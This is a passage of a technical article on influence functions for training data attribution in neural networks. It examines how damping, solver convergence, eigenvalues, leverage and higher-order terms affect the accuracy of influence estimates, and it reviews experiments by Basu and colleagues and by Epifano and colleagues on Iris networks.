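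With a largest eigenvalue of 100, no damping and $\alpha=0.01$, the solver converges in one step along the direction with that eigenvalue. Along the direction with eigenvalue 0.01, the error shrinks by only 0.01% per step and takes about 7,000 steps to halve. Along the direction with eigenvalue −0.02, the error grows. According to *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (2025), heavy damping makes the iteration stable but biases the answer, while light damping reduces the bias but may make the iteration converge slowly or not at all.

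*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping the solver early, after $J$ steps, is roughly equivalent to extra damping of $1/(\alpha J)$, which is 0.1 for 1,000 steps with $\alpha=0.01$. In the worked example, stopping there gives a score of 21.6, close to the 22.5 from explicit damping of 0.1. The negative direction does not noticeably distort the score after 1,000 steps, but after 100,000 steps it alone would contribute more than 20 billion.

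If the largest eigenvalue is again raised to 1,000, the step size has to fall to about 0.001. The same 1,000 steps then amount to damping of 1, and the computed score drops from 21.6 to 2.6, whereas the same increase changed the exact score by only 0.009. An experimenter who saw accuracy fall as the largest eigenvalue grew might blame curvature when the cause was that the solver stopped too soon.

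A finite training run also limits movement along flat directions. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) approximates an example's effect over a stretch of $K$ training steps with learning rate $\eta$. The multiplier for a direction with curvature $\lambda$ is close to $1/\lambda$ when $\lambda$ is large, as in the influence formula, but approaches $\eta K$ when $\lambda$ is small, instead of growing without limit. Damping also limits the multiplier along flat directions, so it has some justification beyond numerical convenience.

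The largest eigenvalue can also affect the score through the damping. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, set the damping to a tenth of the mean eigenvalue. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) sets it to a multiple of the largest absolute eigenvalue, trying multiples from 0.001 to 10 in a toy network trained on eight examples. A few outlying eigenvalues can largely determine the damping in either case. In the worked example, a tenth of the mean is about 2.5, which gives a total of 1.09. If the largest eigenvalue rises to 1,000, the damping rises to about 25 and the total falls to 0.12. Most of that drop comes from a factor common to all scores, so it would hardly affect their ranking.

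Damping values from different papers are hard to compare. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that some implementations add the damping to the curvature of the average loss and others add it to the curvature of the summed loss. With 50,000 examples, damping of 0.01 for the average loss corresponds to 500 for the summed loss.

### Components of real gradients

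The worked example exaggerates the danger of small eigenvalues, because real gradients don't have equal components in every direction. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) found that, in a problem with $k$ classes, the share of the training gradient's squared length along the top $k$ Hessian eigenvectors started small and soon grew close to 1. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards, *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (2024) found a significant share along the top 100 eigenvectors, though it varied with the algorithm, the task and the phase of training.

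Both studies used gradients averaged over many examples, whereas an influence score uses the gradients of single examples. *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary* (2023) examined the gradients of individual inputs. These gradients aligned with the top five Hessian eigenvectors, but not with the bottom five eigenvectors, five random eigenvectors or random directions.

Choe and colleagues give a calculation that explains this pattern. The outer product of a gradient $g$ with itself is the matrix $gg^\top$, which holds the products of all pairs of its entries. Assume that the Hessian equals the average of these matrices over the training examples, and let $g_j$ be the gradient of example $j$. Then

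$$\lambda_i=v_i^\top Hv_i=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n(v_i^\top g_j)^2.$$

Under this assumption, each eigenvalue is the mean squared component of the training gradients along its eigenvector. A typical component therefore has a magnitude of about $\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, which increases with the curvature.

Self-influence is an example's influence score on itself, so its terms are $(v_i^\top g_j)^2/\lambda_i$. Each term averages exactly 1 over the training examples for any positive eigenvalue, because the inverse Hessian magnifies the components along low-curvature directions just enough to offset their smaller size. Damping reduces this average to $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\delta)$.

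| Eigenvalue | Typical component | No damping | Damping 0.01 | Damping 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Total | | 3 | 2.49 | 2.00 |

The eigenvalue −0.02 is missing because an average of squares cannot be negative. The total now changes much less with damping, and the smallest eigenvalue no longer dominates. For two different examples, $a_i$ and $b_i$ can have opposite signs, so the terms can cancel and a score may depend mostly on a few directions.

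Low-curvature directions still matter as a group because there are so many of them. If a Hessian has 10 eigenvalues equal to 100 and 1,000 equal to 0.01, the small ones contribute 1,000 of an average self-influence of 1,010. Damping of 0.1 reduces their contribution to about 91, which is still nine times that of the large ones.

Wang and colleagues tested this on image classifiers trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST). They computed influence using only the directions whose approximate eigenvalues exceeded a threshold, which they lowered from 0.1 to 0.00001 in tenfold steps. Keeping only high-curvature directions lowered the linear datamodeling score (LDS). With an iterative solver, the LDS kept rising after the high-curvature directions had converged, while the flatter ones were still converging.

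Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, compressed the gradients of GPT-2, a small language model, and calculated curvature in only a limited number of directions. The LDS came close to that of the full calculation even when this number was far below the total. Their formula gives every other direction a curvature of zero plus the damping, so the gradient component in that direction still counts, with a multiplier of $1/\delta$. Wang and colleagues, whose results seem at first to show the opposite, left such components out altogether. Together, the results suggest that a score needs the low-curvature components but not their precise eigenvalues, at least once there is damping.

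Choe and colleagues are more willing to discard directions, which they justify using their formula. They regard damping as a soft limit on the number of directions that count, and projection onto fewer directions as a hard limit. Their method was competitive with more computationally demanding ones, but in the experiments that measured accuracy it kept up to 16,384 directions per layer, so it may have retained many of the flatter directions that matter.

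The equal contributions depend on the Gauss-Newton matrix matching the average outer product of the training gradients, which it does only roughly in trained networks. For cross-entropy, the matrix is an average outer product of gradients computed with labels drawn from the model's predictions instead of the training labels. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, therefore count replacing the training labels with predicted ones as a separate approximation.

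In a two-class classifier, the average outer product of the gradients can be much smaller than the Gauss-Newton matrix. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of $p$, the squared slope of the loss with respect to the output is $(1-p)^2$ and the curvature is $p(1-p)$. At $p=0.99$ these are 0.0001 and 0.0099. If a network fits every training label with this confidence, the average outer product is therefore about a hundredth of the Gauss-Newton matrix, and each direction contributes about 0.01 to the average self-influence instead of 1. If the confidence varies between examples, the contributions may also differ between directions.

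The full Hessian departs further from the assumption because it also contains the residual, which is the source of its negative eigenvalues. The residual can make up most of the bulk of eigenvalues near zero, as Papyan found in VGG11. Within this bulk, a training gradient may have a sizeable component along a direction of negative curvature, or in the null space, where the exact formula gives no finite answer. The reassuring numbers in the second table are therefore least reliable for the most troublesome eigenvalues, those that are negative or near zero.

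### Koh and Liang's test without convexity or convergence

Influence estimates can be accurate despite negative eigenvalues, as Koh and Liang showed in an experiment on a convolutional network. With damping of 0.01, their estimates had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of retraining. They had trained the network on a tenth of the MNIST training set for 500,000 iterations, and it was still improving slowly. Another 500,000 iterations, each using all the training data, lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12.

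Koh and Liang also explain why unfinished training need not spoil the comparison. A Newton step moves the parameters to the stationary point of the quadratic approximation. If the gradient $\nabla R$ is not yet zero, then giving example $z$ an extra weight $\varepsilon$ and taking such a step changes the parameters by approximately

$$-H^{-1}\nabla R-\varepsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z).$$

The first term is the progress that training would have made anyway. It doesn't depend on $z$, so to first order it shifts the test loss by the same amount whichever example is removed, which doesn't affect a correlation. The second term is the ordinary influence estimate. This argument requires the parameters to be close to a local minimum, which is plausible because the loss fell so little in the second half-million iterations.

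One success refutes the claim that influence functions always fail on non-convex losses or before convergence, but it is little evidence of how often they succeed. The network was tiny, and its smooth tanh units avoided the kinks of ReLU networks. Koh and Liang report that the trend held beyond the one test image they plotted, which the network had misclassified. But selecting the 100 examples with the largest estimates leaves out those with little influence, and a set that includes large positive and large negative estimates tends to have a higher Pearson correlation. They also report only one damping value for this network, 0.01. The score may have been insensitive to damping, as in the second table, or that value may have suited this network.

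## What determines the error of the first-order approximation

An influence score can be wrong even if the network has converged to a strict local minimum and the solver inverts the Hessian exactly. The formula is a linear approximation of how the parameters respond to reweighting an example, and the true response is curved. For small changes in weight, most of the error comes from omitting the second-order term of the Taylor series.

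### The second-order term

Differentiating the stationarity condition once gave the influence formula, and differentiating it again gives the second-order term. Write $g$ and $H_z$ for the gradient and Hessian of the reweighted example's own loss, and $T$ for the third derivative of the training loss, which records how the Hessian changes as the parameters move. At $\varepsilon=0$ the second differentiation gives

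$$H\theta''+T[\theta',\theta']+2H_z\theta'=0,$$

where $\theta'$ and $\theta''$ are the first and second derivatives of $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$. Let $u=H^{-1}g$, so that $\theta'=-u$. Solving for $\theta''$ and setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$ gives the effect of removing the example:

$$\hat\theta_{-z}-\hat\theta\approx\frac1n u+\frac1{n^2}H^{-1}\Bigl(H_zu-\tfrac12T[u,u]\Bigr).$$

*A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Jordan and Broderick, 2019) derives this term and a recursive rule for all later ones. Every order uses the same inverse Hessian, so computing the extra terms requires no new inversion.

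With a single parameter of curvature $\lambda$, the predicted shift is $s=g/(n\lambda)$, and the correction as a fraction of that shift is

$$\frac{H_z}{n\lambda}-\frac{Ts}{2\lambda}.$$

The error has two parts. The first is the removed example's share of the total curvature, and the second is half the relative change in curvature over the predicted shift. If nothing else changes, a larger $\lambda$ makes both parts smaller.

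The loss $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}t^2+\tfrac16t^3$ has a minimum at $t=0$ and a third derivative of 1. If we add the linear term $-0.01t$, the influence formula predicts that the minimum shifts by $0.01/\lambda$. The true shift $t$ solves $\lambda t+\tfrac12t^2=0.01$.

| Curvature $\lambda$ | First-order estimate | With the second-order term | True shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | −49 | 0.132 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.073 |
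| 1 | 0.01 | 0.00995 | 0.00995 |

The first-order estimate is 37% too large for $\lambda=0.1$ and only 0.5% too large for $\lambda=1$. Adding the second-order term helps at $\lambda=1$ but is useless at $\lambda=0.01$, where the series diverges. Reversing the perturbation to $+0.01t$ makes the approximation worse. At $\lambda=0.1$, the first-order formula then predicts a shift of −0.1, but the loss no longer has a local minimum.

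*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) suggests that a network's curvature may be an upper bound on the approximation error. In this example, the error falls as the curvature rises.

### Linear regression and leverage

In linear regression with squared error, the third derivative is zero and only the $H_z$ part remains. If the removed example has features $x$, its own Hessian is $xx^\top$, and the exact effect of removal is

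$$\hat\theta_{-z}-\hat\theta=\frac{1}{1-h}\cdot\frac1nH^{-1}g,\qquad h=\frac1nx^\top H^{-1}x.$$

The number $h$ is the example's leverage, which lies between 0 and 1. The influence estimate is always $1-h$ times the true shift. Expanding $1/(1-h)$ as $1+h+h^2+\dots$ confirms the derivation above, because the term with a single $h$ equals $\frac{1}{n^2}H^{-1}H_zu$. In the earlier toy case with four numbers, each number had a leverage of 1/4, so the influence estimate was 0.75 when the true shift was 1.

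Leverages add up to the number of parameters. With 100 parameters and 20,000 examples, the average leverage is 0.005 and the error is usually negligible, though it can still be large for an unusual example. Suppose a one-parameter regression has nine examples with $x=1$ and one with $x=9$. The Hessian is 9, the outlier's leverage is 0.9, and the formula predicts a tenth of the true effect of removing it. If all ten examples had $x=3$ instead, the Hessian would still be 9, but each leverage would be 0.1 and each estimate only 10% too small. The estimate can therefore be good or bad for the same eigenvalue, depending on how many examples contribute to it.

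Koh, Ang and colleagues obtained a similar factor for linear two-class classifiers in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019). They compared influence with a Newton step that uses the Hessian of the remaining data, and so accounts for the curvature lost by removing examples. For squared error, the Newton step is exact.

Koh and colleagues then trained regularized logistic regression on five datasets and removed groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. Influence often badly underestimated the size of the effect, while the Newton step came close to retraining on most of the datasets they checked. Most of the error in these models therefore came from the removed examples' curvature, and little came from third derivatives. The predicted and actual effects still ranked the groups similarly, with Spearman correlations of 0.89 to 0.99.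 This agreement isn't guaranteed, because leverage differs between groups, and Koh and colleagues constructed data on which influence and the Newton step have opposite signs.

The curvature of the test loss adds a further error. In the toy case, the formula predicted that the test loss would rise by 0.75, but it actually rose by 1.5. Correcting the shift in $\theta$ from 0.75 to 1 raises the prediction to 1, and the remaining 0.5 comes from this curvature.

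### Very wide networks

Leverage also explains why influence functions can fail in very wide networks. *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime* (Zhang and Zhang, 2021) analyses two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared error and a penalty of strength $\rho$ on the weights' distance from their initial values. As such a network gets wider, it becomes closer to a linear function of its parameters, so the third derivative stops mattering. Training then amounts to a regression with a kernel matrix $K$, whose entries are dot products between the gradients of the network's outputs on pairs of training examples.

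The leverage of an example is its diagonal entry in $K(K+\rho I)^{-1}$. This is at least

$$\frac{\kappa_{\min}}{\kappa_{\min}+\rho},$$

where $\kappa_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $K$. Zhang and Zhang prove that the influence formula misses at least this fraction of the true effect, minus a term from the curvature of the test loss that is usually small. If $\kappa_{\min}=1$, the fraction is 9% for $\rho=10$, 50% for $\rho=1$ and 91% for $\rho=0.1$.

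A larger $\kappa_{\min}$ means a larger error, which is consistent with the cubic example because $\kappa_{\min}$ is an eigenvalue of the kernel matrix and not the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian. With more parameters than examples, many directions have no curvature except what the penalty adds, so the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian is $\rho$. Weakening the penalty lowers that eigenvalue and raises the error, as in the cubic example. A weaker penalty also lets the network fit every example almost exactly. The gradient of each example's loss is then close to zero, and so is its influence estimate, even if removing the example would change the network's predictions.

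The largest eigenvalue of $K$ gives a matching upper bound on the error. This bound is of little use because the eigenvalue grows with the number of training examples, which usually puts the bound close to 100%.

Zhang and Zhang checked the lower bound on two-class subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 5,000 training images each. As they varied $\rho$ from 1/16 to 16, the average error followed the bound well. When they used the exact kernel formula, which includes leverage, they predicted the effects of removal better in wider networks. Between 10,000 and 80,000 hidden units, the Spearman correlation with retraining rose from 0.93 to 0.97 on MNIST and from 0.86 to 0.96 on CIFAR-10. The influence formula's errors were smaller for images with many similar images in the training set, because similar examples share the curvature among them. These results are for networks in which only the first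 layer is trained and the weights barely move, so they may not carry over to deep networks.

### Rescaling a parameter

The size of an eigenvalue also depends on the units of the parameters. Suppose we replace $\theta$ by a new parameter $\phi$ with $\theta=c\phi$. The model's predictions stay the same, but the chain rule multiplies every gradient by $c$, the Hessian by $c^2$ and the third derivative by $c^3$. The influence score becomes

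$$\frac{(c\,g_{\text{test}})(c\,g)}{c^2\lambda}=\frac{g_{\text{test}}\,g}{\lambda},$$

which is the old score. The relative error stays the same too, because the factors of $c$ in $Ts/(2\lambda)$ cancel. With $c=10$ the eigenvalue is 100 times larger, and the score is exactly as accurate as before.

With many parameters, let $\theta=A\phi$ for any invertible matrix $A$. The Hessian becomes $A^\top HA$, each gradient becomes $A^\top g$, and $A$ again cancels out of the score. *Statistical and Computational Guarantees for Influence Diagnostics* (Fisher, Liu and colleagues, 2022) therefore weights errors in the parameters by the Hessian, so that the size of an error does not depend on $A$. In a related argument about generalization, *Sharp Minima Can Generalize for Deep Nets* (Dinh and colleagues, 2017) shows that rescaling the weights of a ReLU network can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp without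 changing the function the network computes.

Damping breaks this invariance. If the eigenvalue and both gradients are 1, the undamped score is 1 and damping of 0.1 lowers it to 0.91. After rescaling with $c=10$, the same damping gives 0.999, and with $c=0.1$ it gives 0.09. If the layers of a network have different scales, one damping value shrinks some layers' contributions to the score much more than others, which can change the ranking of training examples. The same damping also has less effect in a network with larger eigenvalues, which makes networks harder to compare.

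### Published error bounds

Small eigenvalues also dominate the published error bounds. Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2018), in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (statisticians' name for the first-order formula), bound the distance between the estimated and the exact parameters by

$$2C^2\,(1+D\,C_w\,L\,C)\,\Delta^2.$$

- $C$ is an upper bound on the size of the inverse Hessian, which is one over the smallest eigenvalue.
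- $D$ is the number of parameters.
- $C_w$ bounds the typical size of the example weights.
- $L$ measures how fast the examples' Hessians change with the parameters.
- $\Delta$ measures how much the reweighting changes the average gradient and Hessian.

The largest eigenvalue does not appear in the bound. When the bound is multiplied out, it contains $C^3L$, where the three factors of $C$ match the three inverse Hessians in the $T$ part of the second-order term (one outside the bracket and one in each $u$). The bound in the 2019 follow-up by Giordano and colleagues has leading terms $(C^3M+2C^2)\Delta^2$, where $M$ bounds the third derivative and $C$ is slightly larger than before. If the gradients are bounded, removing a fixed number of examples makes $\Delta$ proportional to $1/n$. The error then shrinks as $1/n^2$, faster than the estimated change, which shrinks as $1/n$.

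These bounds require the Hessian to be positive definite throughout a region containing the old and new solutions, but the loss need not be convex everywhere. If a network's Hessian has a zero eigenvalue, $C$ is infinite and the bound places no limit on the error. The error also depends on how well the optimizer has converged. In a gene-expression experiment in the 2018 paper, simple optimizers often stopped at points with fairly large gradients, where the approximation did poorly.

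Koh and colleagues bound the error of the Newton step's prediction by

$$\frac{n\,k^2\,C_f\,C_H\,C_\ell^2}{(\mu+\rho)^3}.$$

Here $k$ is the number of removed examples, $C_f$ limits how steeply the measured quantity varies with the parameters, $C_H$ limits how fast the Hessian changes, and $C_\ell$ is the largest gradient of any training example. The denominator contains the smallest eigenvalue $\mu$ and the strength $\rho$ of the weight penalty. Koh and colleagues sum the loss over examples instead of averaging it, so $\mu$ typically grows with $n$ and the bound again shrinks as $1/n^2$.

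Their bound on the gap between influence and the Newton step depends on the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to $\rho$. This covers the worst case, in which the removed group supplies all the curvature in the direction of the largest eigenvalue, so removing it leaves only the penalty's curvature there. In their experiments the ratio was large, so the bound allowed very poor estimates, but the measured effects followed the estimates closely.

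Fisher and colleagues cover logistic regression and similar convex models. With probability at least $1-\eta$, the squared error of the first-order estimate, per unit of added weight, is at most

$$C'\left\{\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{c'R}{\sqrt{\mu}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{p_\star}{n}\log\frac1\eta}+\varepsilon\right)\right)-1\right]^2+\varepsilon^2\right\}.$$

$R$ limits the third derivative relative to the second, and $\mu$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the expected loss's Hessian. Both $C'$ and $c'$ depend on how large the example's gradient and the other gradients can be, and $C'$ also depends on the example's curvature. The effective dimension $p_\star$ is the population version of the average self-influence from the previous section, and it equals the number of parameters if the model is correct. A small $\mu$ again weakens the guarantee, and the largest eigenvalue does not appear in it.

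### When a large eigenvalue matters

A large eigenvalue $\lambda$ can accompany a large error if the third derivative $T$ grows fast enough with it. For a fixed gradient, the $T$ part of the relative error is proportional to $T/\lambda^2$, so it rises only if $T$ grows faster than $\lambda^2$. If gradients grow as $\sqrt\lambda$, as the previous section suggested, $T$ only has to grow faster than $\lambda^{3/2}$. Rescaling a parameter changes $T$ in proportion to $\lambda^{3/2}$, so it leaves the error unchanged.

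*Finite-sample Analysis of M-estimators using Self-concordance* (Ostrovskii and Bach, 2018) studies two classes of losses. In one, the third derivative is at most a constant times the 3/2 power of the second derivative. In the other, which includes logistic regression, the third derivative is at most a constant times the second derivative. Under either condition, higher curvature alone would not increase the $T$ part of the error. Nobody has shown that deep networks satisfy either condition.

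Making a network deeper can raise both the curvature and the third derivative of its loss. For example, a network that multiplies an input of 1 by the same weight $t$ in each of $d$ layers outputs $t^d$. With a target of 1, its loss is $\tfrac12(t^d-1)^2$. At the minimum $t=1$, the loss has curvature $d^2$ and third derivative $3d^2(d-1)$. Adding $-0.1\,t^d$ to the loss moves the output that minimizes it from 1 to 1.1.

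| Layers | Curvature | Estimated shift in $t$ | True shift in $t$ | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.0488 | 2.4% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.00958 | 4.4% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.000954 | 4.9% |

Curvature and error rise together here, but raising the curvature from 100 to 10,000 hardly changes the error. An error in the parameters also need not cause an error in the prediction. The predicted change in the output is exactly right at every depth, because the slope of the output is $d$ and the estimated shift is $0.1/d$, so their product is always $0.1$.

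The largest eigenvalue has a more direct effect on iterative solvers. The most common one for influence functions is LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm), which runs the iteration from the previous section but estimates the Hessian from a small random batch at each step. Write $B=H+\delta I$ for the damped matrix. LiSSA approximates its inverse by cutting off the series

$$B^{-1}=\alpha\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}(I-\alpha B)^j.$$

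The largest eigenvalue limits the step size $\alpha$. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) shows that the error from truncating the series falls geometrically with the number of terms, at a rate that depends on the spectrum. With $\alpha=1/(\lambda_{\max}+\delta)$, each step removes a fraction $\delta/(\lambda_{\max}+\delta)$ of the error along a flat direction. The number of steps needed for a given accuracy therefore grows in proportion to the ratio of the largest damped eigenvalue to the smallest.

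Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, turned this into a rule for choosing LiSSA's settings. They estimated the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix for five models and, with damping of 5, recommended these values:

| Model | Parameters | Largest eigenvalue | Step size | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 million | 270 | 0.003 | 150 |
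| ResNet-50 | 25 million | 470 | 0.002 | 200 |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 780 | 0.001 | 500 |
| Llama-1 | 7 billion | 1,600 | 0.0005 | 1,000 |
| Mistral | 7 billion | 5,600 | 0.0002 | 2,000 |

The rule is to run $2/(\alpha\delta)$ steps, which leaves about 14% of the error along the flattest directions. A damping of 5 is heavy, but with a damping of 0.01 the same rule would require a million steps for Mistral.

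The Hessian of a small batch can have much larger eigenvalues than the average Hessian over all the data, so a small enough step size does not guarantee convergence. Klochkov and Liu recommend a batch size of at least about twice the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one. For the language models, this is between 30 and 200 tokens, less than one typical training sequence. For ResNet-18, it is about 100 images. Batches of 10 images converged more slowly, even after averaging ten runs.

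Klochkov and Liu also compared LiSSA's scores for the two ResNets with the results of fine-tuning on an objective that the damped formula approximates. The two agreed for some training images, and both were close to zero for others. For a third group, both were large but disagreed, which they attribute to fine-tuning moving the model too far for a quadratic approximation to be accurate. A better solver would not remove that error. Bae and colleagues measured solver and linearization errors separately.

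Other solvers depend less on the spread of the eigenvalues. According to Fisher and colleagues, the number of steps in the conjugate gradient method grows only with the square root of the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues. But each step uses the full training set, which is why *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* describes the method as less common for neural networks. The solver ASTRA uses an approximate Hessian to rescale the parameters before solving, which brings the eigenvalues closer together.

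## Experiments on the largest eigenvalue and accuracy

The published error bounds depend mainly on the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, but the dispute about neural networks concerns the largest. Basu and colleagues found that as small networks got deeper, influence estimates became less accurate and the largest eigenvalue rose, and they attributed the loss of accuracy partly to this rise in curvature. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 50 training runs for each network. They also saw the eigenvalue rise, but accuracy did not change significantly, so they rejected the explanation.

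Both groups used the Iris dataset, which has four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. A network for such data can be small enough for a computer to compute the full Hessian and invert it exactly. For example, a network with eight hidden layers of five units each has 253 parameters.

### Accuracy and curvature as networks grow

Basu and colleagues trained each network for 60,000 steps of gradient descent on the full dataset. They chose the test flower with the highest loss and the 16.6% of training flowers with the most influence on it, which is at most 25 flowers. They removed these one at a time, each time retraining from a warm start for 7,500 steps. They measured accuracy as the Spearman correlation between the estimated and measured changes in test loss.

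Weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, made the largest difference to the correlation. In a network with one hidden layer of five units, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular, so Basu and colleagues added damping of 0.001 before inverting it.

Larger networks gave worse estimates. The correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the width rose from 8 to 50 units. In both tanh and ReLU networks, the correlation also fell considerably as depth increased to eight layers, and the largest eigenvalue rose steadily with depth.

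Basu and colleagues compared the exact inverse Hessian with the stochastic solver that larger networks require, and correlations were only slightly lower with the solver. The gap was wider in deeper networks, but accuracy fell with depth even with the exact inverse, so solver error was not the main cause of the decline.

Basu and colleagues also compared how far the parameters moved in retraining with how far the influence formula predicted. The rankings of these distances agreed less in deeper networks, especially beyond five layers. They took this as a sign that the first-order Taylor approximation was failing, possibly because of the higher curvature. They listed large curvature as one of four possible causes of bad estimates, along with different solutions from different initializations, errors in the approximate inverse, and differences in the loss landscape between architectures.

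### Other explanations for the decline

The largest eigenvalue and the error both rose with depth, but depth also changes other things. Going from one hidden layer to eight raises the number of parameters from 43 to 253. It can also raise the third derivative of the loss, which enters the second-order error directly. Either change could make the estimates worse even if the largest eigenvalue stayed the same.

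The evidence on width is weaker still, because Basu and colleagues plotted the largest eigenvalue only against depth. Width also adds flat directions. If the network has one hidden layer, going from 8 to 50 units raises the number of parameters from 67 to 403. There are three classes, so each flower contributes at most two directions to the Gauss-Newton matrix, and 150 flowers contribute at most 300. At 50 units, at least 103 directions therefore have no Gauss-Newton curvature unless weight decay adds some.

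The comparison of distances probably reflects these flat directions more than the steep ones. If the gradient component along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ typically has size $\sqrt\lambda$, that direction adds $(\sqrt\lambda/\lambda)^2=1/\lambda$ to the squared distance. A direction with eigenvalue 100 then adds 0.01, and one with eigenvalue 0.01 adds 100. Retraining may also stop before the parameters have moved their full distance along the flat directions. At a learning rate of 0.001, for example, 7,500 steps of plain gradient descent multiply a gradient component by at most 7.5, while an influence function with damping of 0.001 can multiply it by up to 1,000. A mismatch in distance could therefore come from unfinished retraining rather than a failure of the Taylor approximation.

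Basu and colleagues came closest to testing for a causal effect when they varied the strength of weight decay in a deeper network. Raising it from 0.03 to 0.075 improved the correlation from 0.47 to 0.72 and substantially lowered the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. But their penalty, $\rho\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, adds $2\rho$ to every eigenvalue, so the curvature in flat directions rose from about 0.06 to about 0.15. In theory, that change alone should improve the estimates. The penalty also directly raises the largest eigenvalue, so that eigenvalue must have fallen because the network settled on different weights.

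Chance may explain part of the width result. Basu and colleagues report no repeated runs or statistical test for Iris, and each correlation comes from at most 25 flowers. If we treat the flowers as independent draws, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.62 to 0.92 for the correlation of 0.82 and about 0.20 to 0.79 for 0.56. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in eleven. Chance is a less likely explanation because the correlation fell consistently as the width rose, but the intervals leave out variation from random initialization. The gap between 0.97 and 0.508 is much too large to be noise of this kind.

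### Fifty runs of each network

To measure the variation between runs, Epifano and colleagues trained networks of increasing depth with five units per layer, and networks of increasing width with one hidden layer. They also tried two methods that they hoped would make the results less sensitive to random initialization. The first, stochastic weight averaging, replaces the final weights with an average of weights from different points in training. The second, a Bayesian neural network, gives each weight a probability distribution instead of a single value.

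Their procedure differed from the original in more than the number of runs:

| | Basu and colleagues | Epifano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of each network | No repeats reported | 50 |
| Layers used for influence and retraining | All | Last layer only |
| Inverse Hessian | Exact, and stochastic for comparison | Stochastic |
| Damping | 0.001 for the singular Hessian | 0.01 |
| Training flowers removed | The most influential 16.6% | The 40 with the highest loss |
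| Largest eigenvalue | Rose with depth | Rose with depth and width, according to the text |
| Spearman correlation | Fell with depth and width | No significant change |

The two groups agree that regularization helps. Epifano and colleagues got better estimates with weight decay than without it, and their best estimates came from Bayesian networks, whose loss also has a regularizing term. Weight averaging improved the estimates for networks without weight decay but made little difference for those with it. Epifano and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.85 for one network with weight decay and a single hidden layer of five units. Basu and colleagues reported 0.97 for a network of that size.

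They tested the effect of size with a one-way analysis of variance, which compares differences between group averages with the variation within each group. For the Spearman correlation, the p-value was above 0.5 in every case, so differences this large would be common even if size had no effect. For the largest eigenvalue, the p-value given in the text is below 0.05. They concluded from this that the eigenvalue rises with size without making the estimates worse, and that the earlier result came from a lack of statistical rigor.

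They limited this conclusion to small models and datasets. On larger image datasets, their own estimates also got much worse as networks grew. They suspected that high curvature in those cases undermines both the retraining procedure and the use of Spearman correlation to judge it.

### Influence in the last layer only

The restriction to the last layer is the biggest difference between the experiments. With the hidden layers held fixed, the last layer of a classifier is a logistic regression on their outputs, so its cross-entropy loss is convex no matter how deep the network is. Epifano and colleagues use a small Iris network as their example of a convex loss. An experiment restricted to the last layer can hardly test whether non-convexity harms influence estimates.

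The experiment by Epifano and colleagues is also a weak test of depth, because it used only the part of the Hessian that belongs to the last layer. Basu and colleagues had inverted the Hessian of all 253 parameters at a depth of eight. With five units per layer and three classes, the last layer has 18 parameters at every depth. Extra layers could still affect accuracy by changing the inputs to the last layer, but they did not make the calculation larger.

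The curvature of the last layer can also be far below that of the whole network. In the toy network with output $ab$ and target 1, suppose $b$ is the last layer's weight. At $a=0.1$ and $b=10$, the largest eigenvalue of the full Hessian is about 100, but the curvature along $b$ alone is 0.01. Epifano and colleagues appear to have measured the largest eigenvalue for the whole network. If so, their result means that last-layer estimates can stay accurate while curvature increases in the rest of the network. Basu and colleagues' claim about estimates for all layers could still be true.

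### The statistical tests in the replication

Epifano and colleagues contradict themselves about whether the largest eigenvalue rose. In the text, they write that it increased with width and depth, but in the caption of the figure that plots it, they write that the same kind of test found no difference for any model. The version published in *Neural Networks* has the same contradiction. If the text is right, they raised the curvature and saw no loss of accuracy, which is evidence against a link between the two. If the caption is right, the curvature hardly changed and the experiment could not have tested the link. They have published their code and raw results, so another researcher could check which is right.

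The caption for the accuracy results is confusing too. It says the Bayesian networks are significantly better in almost all cases, then says there is no significant difference between model types. It also gives the p-value only as above 0.05, so the result could be a borderline 0.06.

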